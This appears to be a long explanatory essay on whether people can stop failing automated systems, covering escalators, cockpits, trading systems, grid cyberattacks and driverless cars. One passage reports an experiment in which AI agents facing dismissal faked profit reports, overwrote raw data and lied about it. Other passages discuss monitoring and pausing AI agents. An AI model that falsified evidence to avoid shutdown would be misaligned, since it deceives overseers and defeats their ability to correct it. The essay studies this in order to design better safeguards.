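A local breaker or a main switch helps only if someone operates it before the harm is done. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, reach the control and wait for it to take effect. If an accident takes 30 seconds to develop and the machine needs 10 seconds to stop, the person has 20 seconds for everything else. Moving the button closer might save two of those seconds, while a clearer alarm might save ten. At Salem in 1983, operators shut the reactor down by hand in about 3 seconds, but they were already watching the water level, and most people who need an override are less prepared.

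### Twenty minutes beside a marked button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, outside Boston. His coat caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video in which more than a dozen commuters walk past him. Perez adds that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

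A button is about as simple as an override can be. Some passers-by may not have understood what they were seeing. The two who pulled at him had evidently decided to help, but apparently did not think of pressing it. Bystanders are usually more active than this. Philpot and colleagues (2020), whom Perez cites, found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts caught on camera.

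The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that anyone may press the button. On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and a fellow rider stopped it, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman escaped with a hand injury. In June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge, and the trapped person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

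The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to show that it did. The rider who pressed the button in July was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and so was well placed to see what had happened and reach the button. Many riders had also learned about the button from news coverage of McCluskey's death, whether or not they saw the campaign.

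Encouraging people to use a button also encourages some to misuse it. The English train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Perez notes that railways have long relied on penalties to discourage this, and that the alarm handle in a 1933 rule book carried a warning of a £5 fine. For a railway, the delays are probably worth accepting to have an alarm that anyone can reach. But frequent false alarms can make staff slower to believe a real one.

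### Why pilots continue a bad approach

Airline pilots have training that escalator riders lack, but they also hesitate. An approach to a runway is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, is descending too steeply or does not have its flaps set for landing. If it is still unstable below a certain height, most airlines require the pilots to climb away and try again (a go-around). Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable, and pilots would abandon only about 120 of them.

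To find out why, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used a survey of 2,340 pilots. Many had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one event or the other, which made the two groups comparable. The pilots rated several statements on a six-point scale.

| Average score | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a continued approach |
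|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling of threat | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |

The two groups were about equally confident in their flying and in their employers' support, but they differed in how dangerous they thought the approach was. Part of this difference probably reflected real conditions, since the pilots who went around were more likely to report wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Pilots may also have adjusted their memories to justify what they did. Fewer than half of those who continued the approach had discussed going around.

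According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, the vast majority of continued unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, which reinforces the habit of continuing them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority makes the same point in *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), and estimates from 2024–2025 data that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse outcome 80 to 100 times more likely. Even at that higher rate, adverse outcomes can be too rare for most pilots to experience one.

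Pilots also have a reasonable objection to the rule. Go-arounds carry their own risks, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, in one out of ten. Many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis agreed that the existing guidelines might demand go-arounds when the risk was very low. People who think a rule is too strict are less likely to follow it when it matters. However, the 3% is not inevitable, since a couple of airlines told the researchers off the record that their compliance was close to 100%.

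Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set compliance targets and follow up every continued unstable approach without punishing the crew. They prioritize automatic alerts, which might be the most effective single measure. An alert leaves the decision to the pilots, but they don't have to judge whether the approach is unstable while busy with the landing.

### When an alarm has a familiar explanation

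The operators at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014 failed at an earlier step. They noticed the alarms, which began at 2:51 a.m., but misunderstood them, blaming condensed water for the high pressure in their pipes. If water had caused 99 of the last 100 such alarms, an operator who always blamed water would have been right 99 times.

The mistake also led the workers to drain the pipes, the usual remedy for water, and liquid methyl mercaptan escaped into the building, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. They needed an instrument that could show whether the liquid in the pipe was water or methyl mercaptan. A stop button would not have helped, because they thought they were dealing with a routine nuisance, and a second pressure gauge would only have repeated the first alarm.

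Sometimes people have no alarm to respond to. Perez cites a factory in Glasgow that exploded in 2004 after a corroded underground pipe leaked gas into the basement. The basement had no gas detector, so nobody had a reason to shut off the gas.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A crew can also choose the correct override but be unable to operate it. In October 2018 and March 2019, 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes after a program repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

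The program, MCAS, acted when the wings appeared to meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. It used an electric motor to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could also run the motor with thumb switches. Two cutout switches between their seats disconnected the motor, and pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a hand wheel connected to it by cables. The cutout switches and the wheel were physical overrides.

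Indonesia's final accident report (2019) describes two Lion Air crews who flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. The first crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the trim by hand with the wheel. They did not tell the maintenance engineers they had needed the switches. The next morning's crew never used the cutout switches. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his thumb switch before the aircraft crashed into the sea. The manuals did not mention MCAS, so the second crew had to work out what was happening amid several other warnings.

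By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and referred pilots to the cutout switches. The timeline in Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019) shows that the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches quickly.

| Time since MCAS first acted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 9 seconds |
| 20 seconds | MCAS moved it nose-down again |
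| 35 seconds | The first officer called for the cutout switches |
| 41 seconds | MCAS sent a third command, and the stabiliser did not move |
| 1 minute 46 seconds | The first officer offered to try the wheel |
| 1 minute 54 seconds | He said it was not working |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The pilots briefly used the thumb switches, and the stabiliser moved, so the motor was on again |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time |

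The cutout switches worked as designed, but they froze the stabiliser in a position that still pushed the nose down. To correct it by hand, the pilots had to turn a wheel against the force of the air. That force grows with the square of speed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its 340-knot limit. The pilots were also pulling back on their control columns to keep the nose up, which added to the load on the mechanism the wheel turned.

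Boeing warned in its training manual that moving a badly positioned stabiliser by hand might take both pilots' strength. In extreme cases they might have to relieve the load by easing off the controls, which makes the nose drop and the aircraft lose height. The crew's aircraft was only a few thousand feet above the ground. They apparently turned the motor back on because they had no other way to move the stabiliser, which let MCAS act again.

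Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. In its comments on the final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures. If they had reduced power and used the thumb switches to bring the nose up fully before disconnecting the motor, the wheel would have been easier to turn, or they might not have needed it. That is probably true, but the override then depends on pilots doing several things in the correct order during the first minute of an emergency. Pilots who rarely use the wheel may also lose the skill.

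The House Transportation Committee's staff report (2020) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within 4 seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew took about 40 seconds while dealing with several alarms at once.

On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cutout switches stopped only the automatic commands and left the pilots' thumb switches working, the Seattle Times reported in 2019. Boeing changed this on the MAX, so that either switch disconnected the motor from both the automatic commands and the thumb switches. With the older arrangement, the Ethiopian pilots might have been able to stop MCAS and still use the motor to raise the nose. Manual controls need to be tested at the speeds and loads of the emergencies they are meant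 for, by people of ordinary strength who have not been told what will fail.

### Evidence from outside the system

The Ethiopian captain also had misleading instruments. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the airflow. The left one read 74.5 degrees, which is implausible for an airliner that has just taken off, while the right one never rose above 15.3. MCAS used only the left sensor on that flight. The same sensor distorted the captain's speed and altitude displays and set off the stall-warning vibration in his control column. One faulty part therefore caused the automation's mistake and gave the captain apparent evidence that the automation was right.

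The first officer's displays used the other sensor. Comparing two instruments shows that one is wrong but not which one. A third that doesn't share their sensors can usually show which, which is why airliners carry standby instruments. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the US regulator required MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a steep angle.

Danzig's case for analog gauges applies here too, because a person who triggers an override needs instruments that are as separate from the digital system as the override's wiring. On a water tank, a glass tube on the side would be enough. The instrument also has to measure something relevant to the decision. For example, an independent electricity meter can show whether a pump is running, but not whether water is reaching the tank.

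An AI system may alter the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. Perez describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents managing finances faced dismissal. Some faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. A manager who read only the agents' reports would have had no reason to stop them, but the bank's statement would have shown the loss. The experiment was deliberately stressful, so it shows that agents can do this, but not that they often do.

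Outsiders can also provide independent evidence. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, according to Perez, even though it had the most control over them.

### Knight Capital and the limits of human speed

Even with good evidence, a person may act too slowly. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to stock exchanges. The eighth still contained an old function, and a setting that the new software used for something else switched it on. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million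 trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost an average of more than $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a delay, because it is an average and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. At that rate, Knight would have lost $10 million if an operator had noticed, understood and stopped the problem in one minute, and $102 million if that had taken ten minutes.

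Before trading began that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, the staff misunderstood it and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse by activating the old function on those servers too. Stopping all orders first and then looking for the cause would have cost much less.

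An automatic limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block trading. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have tripped in less than a second.

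A system this fast should trip automatically, but a person should reset it. The automatic trip covers the steps a person has no time for, and it needs only one measurement and one threshold. Deciding whether the cause is gone can wait for a person. If Knight's limit had reset itself after a minute, the faulty server would have started trading again.

MCAS was an automatic safeguard, but it relied on a single sensor and activated again about 5 seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. An automatic trip can do harm when its measurement is wrong, so it suits cases where a mistaken trip does little damage. Halting one firm's trading loses it some business, but pushing an aircraft's nose down near the ground can kill everyone on board.

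Many AI agents fall between a trading system and an aircraft. They work quickly but have no single number, like a trading position, that could trigger a trip. Monitoring programs may partly make up for this. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), which Perez cites, Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor that detected 94.7% of violations by AI agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent took a step every 5 seconds, a person would have less than 20 seconds to read the warning and respond. It would be more realistic to pause the agent automatically and have a person decide whether to let it continue. But the monitor is also a program, so the pause needs a hardwired backup if the agent can reach the computer the monitor runs on.

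### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. He settled their disagreements with rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided the hard cases himself. After he excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

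In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private institutions, 58 were orders from government agencies and 41 came from courts. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, the category closest to a kill switch.

Perez also classified whether a stop had been possible. His totals imply that available stops were used in 238 incidents and went unused in 340, or about 59% of the time. This is the closest figure to a non-use rate for AI, but "available" stops include much more than buttons, such as a company's ability to withdraw a product and a regulator's power to suspend a permit.

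In the other 632 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required was missing. What was missing depended strongly on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 80% |

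The last row is weaker evidence for physical overrides than the 80% makes it appear. Of the 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice, where a switch on a motor would be no use. Another 24 involved vehicles and robots. In the two that Perez describes, the machine failed to detect the danger. A Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child. Both machines could stop, but an additional stop button would not have helped them with the first step, noticing the danger.

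Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18% of incidents with ordinary tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision and 32% with systems that act over several steps with little supervision. The data do not show why, but people may watch autonomous systems more closely, or those systems may cause more obvious harm.

The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often AI goes unstopped. The two models' labels matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the labels matched and changed five. He has no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps. He also chose to count deepfakes and similar content as legal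 gaps, which raises the legal share for every category except physical harm. His preregistered hypotheses did not include the breakdown by type of harm.

The definition of a stop is also debatable. Uber suspending its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but the mall withdrawing its robots within days does not. The grounding of the 737 MAX counts too, although it came after both crashes. So even the 20% of incidents with a stop include some where it came only after people had been harmed.

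## Have manual and analog backups worked in power grids and industrial plants?

After people stop a faulty system, someone still has to do its work. On December 23, 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, and the companies' staff restored it by hand within about six hours.

### Ukraine in 2015

At a substation, large circuit breakers connect and disconnect the power lines. Dispatchers normally operate them from a distant control room. When a dispatcher clicks on the screen, the command travels through a server and a network to a small converter at the substation, which passes it to the breaker's controls.

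The intruders had stolen passwords in advance and used this same route. Malware helped them get in, but they opened the breakers with ordinary commands in the companies' control software. At one company, operators watched the cursors move across their screens and open the breakers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). That report counts over 50 affected substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), an earlier report by E-ISAC, the grid industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training company, counted at least 27 and described that figure as low.

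They also made the damage hard to undo. They corrupted the converters' built-in software, so dispatchers could not have closed the breakers again even from a clean computer. They erased control-room computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers there. SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. One company lost 30 substations at about 3:30 p.m., which cut power to 80,000 customers, and had restored service by 6:56 p.m. The crews succeeded because they could close the breakers without using the converter, the server or the dispatcher's screen. E&E News credits the recovery to manual controls that had survived from Soviet times.

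The intruders had used the grid's own breakers to cut the power, so the staff needed a physical override that could turn it back on. A kill switch would have been useless here because it could only have shut things off.

The Ukrainian companies restored power sooner than automation. Idaho National Laboratory found that they were still operating substations by hand more than two months after the attack. Sobczak and Behr (2016) explain in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the worst-hit companies did not trust their networks enough to resume normal operation. Staffing 50 substations for manual operation, with one person at each around the clock, takes 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people on 40-hour weeks. A company needs fewer people if crews travel to a substation only when a breaker has to move, but it then responds more slowly.

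Conditions in Ukraine also made recovery easier. The intruders left the transformers and power lines intact. Sobczak and Behr note that the day was unusually mild for December, that many customers were used to power cuts, and that hospitals had generators. SANS praised the crews but warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

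### When attackers expect a manual recovery

A year later, intruders attacked Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage transmission grid, and about a fifth of Kyiv lost power, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*. Softpedia's *New power outage experienced in Ukraine due to possible hack* reported that staff again switched to manual control. Power was fully restored at 1:05 a.m. on December 18, a little over an hour after the outage began, according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017).

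Researchers suspect that the outage was caused by Industroyer, malware that could send commands to breakers without a person moving a cursor. Dragos argued in 2019 that its designers had also planned for a manual recovery. The malware contained code to disable protective relays, the devices that open a breaker when the current on a line is dangerous, but a programming mistake kept that code from working. If it had worked, crews closing breakers by hand could have reconnected lines with no protection and damaged the equipment. Dragos inferred the plan from the code, so it is less certain than the outage itself. Whatever the designers intended, a crew that takes over by hand needs a way to check the relays at the substation, because the control screens may show them as healthy when they are disabled.

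### Poland in 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce heat and electricity. Poland formally attributed the attacks it had disclosed in January to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

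The intruders destroyed the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator. The operator lost remote control, but the farms kept generating, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber emergency team. Nobody had to take over by hand, because generation did not depend on the link. However, such substations are usually unstaffed, so if the operator had needed less power from the farms that day, it would probably have had to send people to the sites. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

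At the larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software stopped a program that was already overwriting files on more than 100 computers, and no analog backup was involved.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to testing fallback. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the intruders switched industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. From about 7:30 a.m., staff reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backup copies. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

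Those backups were digital, so the case provides little evidence about analog controls, though it is good evidence for having skilled people on site with clean copies of their programs. It also shows two ways a recovery can go wrong. Maintenance was under way, so the staff blamed a contractor's mistake, much as the operators at La Porte had blamed water. The intruders also stayed in the network until about 10:10 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, so they could have stopped the restored controllers again.

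Disconnecting the plant from outside networks before reloading the programs would have prevented a second attack only if staff had found and cut the connection the intruders had used. After failing to get through the plant's firewall, the intruders came in through a controller with its own mobile modem, on a private network that the plant shared with a wind farm they had already broken into. Unplugging only the internet line would have left them connected.

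### The American case for simplicity

Some American engineers had argued for keeping older controls before the Ukrainian blackouts. *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, a 2015 paper by Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, called for people and non-programmable backup controls at the grid's most vital points. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The paper pointed out that hundreds of digital devices now support every major piece of grid equipment, with parts and software from countless suppliers. E&E News recounts its example of "Fred", the kind of employee who once slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when someone told him to. The paper argued that utilities might have to rehire some Freds or build controls that nobody can reach from outside.

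The attack in Ukraine prompted Congress to consider the idea. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act proposed a two-year pilot programme for national laboratories to help volunteer companies protect their most critical systems. The House text on BillSponsor lists "analog and nondigital control systems" first among the technologies to evaluate. The Senate passed the bill in December 2018, but it died in the House, according to LegiScan's *US SB79*. A new version passed the Senate in June 2019 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, Utility Dive reported, and became law that December. The Senate had proposed $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, according to ExecutiveGov. Those sums would cover research but not the refitting of a national grid.

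The programme's best-known public result is "cyber-informed engineering", an approach in which engineers consider attacks while they are still designing the equipment. A task force set up under the law helped produce the Department of Energy's 2022 strategy for it. The programme has produced much less public evidence on how particular analog devices perform compared with digital ones, so it has not settled the argument that led to the law.

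Idaho National Laboratory had developed a related method, consequence-driven engineering, which Bochman helped to promote. Engineers start with the few events that would be disastrous for the organisation and trace everything those events depend on. They then work out how an attacker could cause each one, and change the equipment so that the attack no longer works. For a distribution company like those in Ukraine, the disastrous event might be a regional blackout lasting days. Engineers would trace it from the breakers back to the converters, and might then stock spare converters and install a switch at each breaker that disconnects remote commands. The method often leads to an analog solution, though it doesn't require one.

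### Adding a pressure switch to a digital system

Suppose a computer controls a compressor that normally keeps an air tank at 6 bar, and the tank is safe up to 10 bar. An intruder or a faulty AI planner could run the compressor continuously while the screen still showed 6 bar. A hardwired pressure switch would limit the danger.

| Pressure | What acts |
|---|---|
| 6 bar | The computer holds the pressure here |
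| 7 bar | The computer sounds an alarm |
| 8 bar | The pressure switch stops the compressor |
| 10 bar | A relief valve lets air out |

The engineer chooses a limit that normal operation never reaches, here 8 bar. The switch has its own connection to the tank, because a blockage in a pipe shared with the computer's sensor would cut both off from the tank. Air from the tank pushes a flexible disc in the switch against a spring. If the disc has an area of 5 square centimetres, the air pushes with a force of 300 newtons at 6 bar and 400 newtons at 8 bar. The engineer tightens the spring so that it gives way at 400 newtons, which opens an electrical contact.

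That contact is wired in series with the computer's output, in the circuit that holds the compressor's relay closed. The motor runs only when the computer commands it and the contact is closed. The computer can still stop the compressor but can't keep it running above 8 bar. A latch keeps the contact open until someone resets it by hand. A stop button in the same circuit would let a person stop the compressor too.

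To test the switch, a technician closes it off from the tank, raises its pressure with a hand pump and checks that the compressor stops at 8 bar. Some analog devices are harder to test. A mechanical overspeed trip on a steam turbine has a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft. When the shaft turns too fast, the bolt flies outward and releases the steam valve. A full test traditionally requires running the turbine too fast on purpose, which is one reason many plants have changed to electronic trips.

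The pressure switch blocks one dangerous result, whatever causes it. It would not have stopped the attacks in Ukraine or Poland, because the intruders switched equipment off instead of pushing it past a limit. Protecting against those attacks requires a manual way to run the equipment, which is harder to install than a switch.

### What official guidance asks of AI

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advised companies to practise running or shutting down their plants safely after hackers break in. Companies should assume in their plans that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice applies equally to an AI controller that has gone wrong, because in both cases operators must keep the plant safe when they can't trust its control system.

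In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber agency, with partners in several other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies ask companies to keep people responsible for safety, add fail-safes so that a failing AI does not disrupt the plant, and be able to keep operating without the AI. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The guidance is voluntary, and a company could probably follow it with a bypass button that still depends on software.

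Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose dividing work between AI and people according to speed and consequences. Automation would balance a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. A person would supervise routine operation and could take over. Restoring service after a failure would require a person's approval at each important step, and in a major crisis people would set the goals and limits. The scheme fits what happened in Ukraine, where people restored the power. But the proposal is conceptual and untested, and it relies on people having practised a role they rarely perform.

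Interest in giving AI more control is growing. Energy Central's *"Human in the loop" isn't enough*, a post from March 2026, reports that people in the industry were discussing how to let AI agents operate grid systems within the compliance rules. The post opposes this and argues that leaving the final decision to a person is not enough if the AI can talk that person into a mistake. An independent gauge at the substation would also help guard against this.

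### Proving that people can still run the plant

In a field test at a chemical plant in Japan, Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation process for 35 days. Plants with such controllers normally keep independent shutdown systems, so people can still stop the plant. It is less certain that they could keep it running for several days without the AI.

A 2026 proposal would require plants to show through drills that they could operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits for safety and quality. Each plant would set conditions in advance for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control, so that the operator at the console could act without waiting for the AI team's permission. Managers would measure how long staff took to stabilise the plant by hand, perhaps with a target of 30 minutes, and how many of them had ever practised. After an incident,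 the AI would at first only give advice while people ran the plant.

The proposal illustrates its case with an imagined exercise in which a junior operator realises that they have never run the equipment with the AI off. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that real plants have reached this point. Plants could check with drills, although drills are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving reliability. If a plant passes ten drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After twenty passes, it could still be as high as 14%. Staff who know the date of a drill will also do better than staff surprised at night. Simulators make surprise drills safer, but they can't show whether a real valve has seized.

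Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even with little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. If plant operators are similar, a drill that only checks whether they can turn the valves could miss the skills they are most likely to have lost.

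A study of doctors in Poland points to a similar risk with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. The clinics had been using AI for only a few months, though, so the result is still a warning for plants.

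### Cost, distance and speed

Critics of analog backups argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and preferred better patches and more secure code. The Polish attacks partly support his view. Many of the devices the intruders destroyed still had their factory passwords, and changing a password costs far less than installing a manual control. But good defences sometimes fail, and then a company without a fallback has to wait until it can repair its computers. Most sites should change their factory passwords first and reserve manual controls for equipment whose loss would be intolerable.

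Staffing is a harder problem. Marty Edwards, then director of the US government's ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states. If ten crews have to visit 50 substations and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, they finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes, about as long as it took in Ukraine. If the substations are farther apart and each visit takes two hours, the work takes 10 hours, or 20 with only five crews. A company can calculate this for its own territory before it promises a manual fallback.

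Some grid failures happen too quickly for manual control, however many staff are available. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at a rate of roughly f × ΔP/(2H), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of supply, and H is the energy stored in spinning generators, measured in seconds of full output. If a 50-hertz grid loses 10% of its supply and H is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically at 49 hertz, which the grid would reach in 2 seconds at that rate. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that normally add little or none of this stored energy. If solar and wind replaced enough spinning generators to reduce H to 2 seconds, the grid would reach 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds.

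Fred could run his substation by hand because analog devices did the fastest work automatically. In older power stations, a mechanical governor used spinning weights to open the steam valve when the turbine slowed down. In an inverter, software does that work, adjusting the output many times faster than a person could. Dispatchers never had to do this work in either case, and they could not have reacted in time.

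A grid with many inverters therefore needs an automatic fallback as well as a manual one. Each inverter could return to a simple, fixed program stored on site that ignores remote commands and any supervising AI. This program would still be software, but engineers could test it far more thoroughly than a large AI model. Utilities could also keep some hydroelectric or other conventional generators to restart small sections of the grid, which crews would then connect by hand. At a wind or solar farm, the physical override is the breaker that disconnects the site. Opening it at one faulty farm does little harm, but disconnecting hundreds of farms at once could cause a blackout.

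## How can people stop driverless vehicles, drones and weapons?

Whoever stops a moving machine has to consider where it will end up. A driverless car can fail in the middle of a junction, and an aircraft can fail over a town. Wind turbines, by contrast, stay where they are when a wind farm's automation fails.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that this is only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and the engineering document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope.

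The car may stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive slowly to a parking place. Stopping in the lane requires the least from a system that may be faulty, but it leaves the car in traffic. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph, and about 114 metres from 65 mph. A car stopped just beyond a bend may therefore be a nuisance on a city street but a deadly obstacle on a motorway. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep moving while something is wrong.

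Several people can intervene, mostly through software.

| Who | What they can do | What the intervention depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over, on a screen or in an app | The car's software |
| Remote staff | Answer the car's questions, immobilise it or have it moved | The mobile network and the car's software |
| The company | Tell the whole fleet to park or leave an area | The same network and software |
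| Police and fire crews | Call the company, or operate the car by hand if it has controls | A phone line, or the controls in the car |

### The Cruise accident

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator. Koopman combined the timelines from both investigations.

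| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected and saw it already moving |
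| 5.8 | A slipping wheel, caused by her legs, triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it braked hard only after hitting her. It then stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

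Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software either kept the car stopped or pulled it out of traffic, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. This time it classified a frontal collision as a side impact and started to pull over. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense, but the system as designed could not recognise a person under the car, even though a side camera showed her legs throughout.

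Remote staff could not have pressed a stop button in time to prevent the dragging, because they connected up to 3 seconds after it began and still had to understand what they were seeing. One operator remembered seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff. This would be an interlock, which keeps the car still until a person releases it. It would have prevented the dragging without requiring anyone to react quickly.

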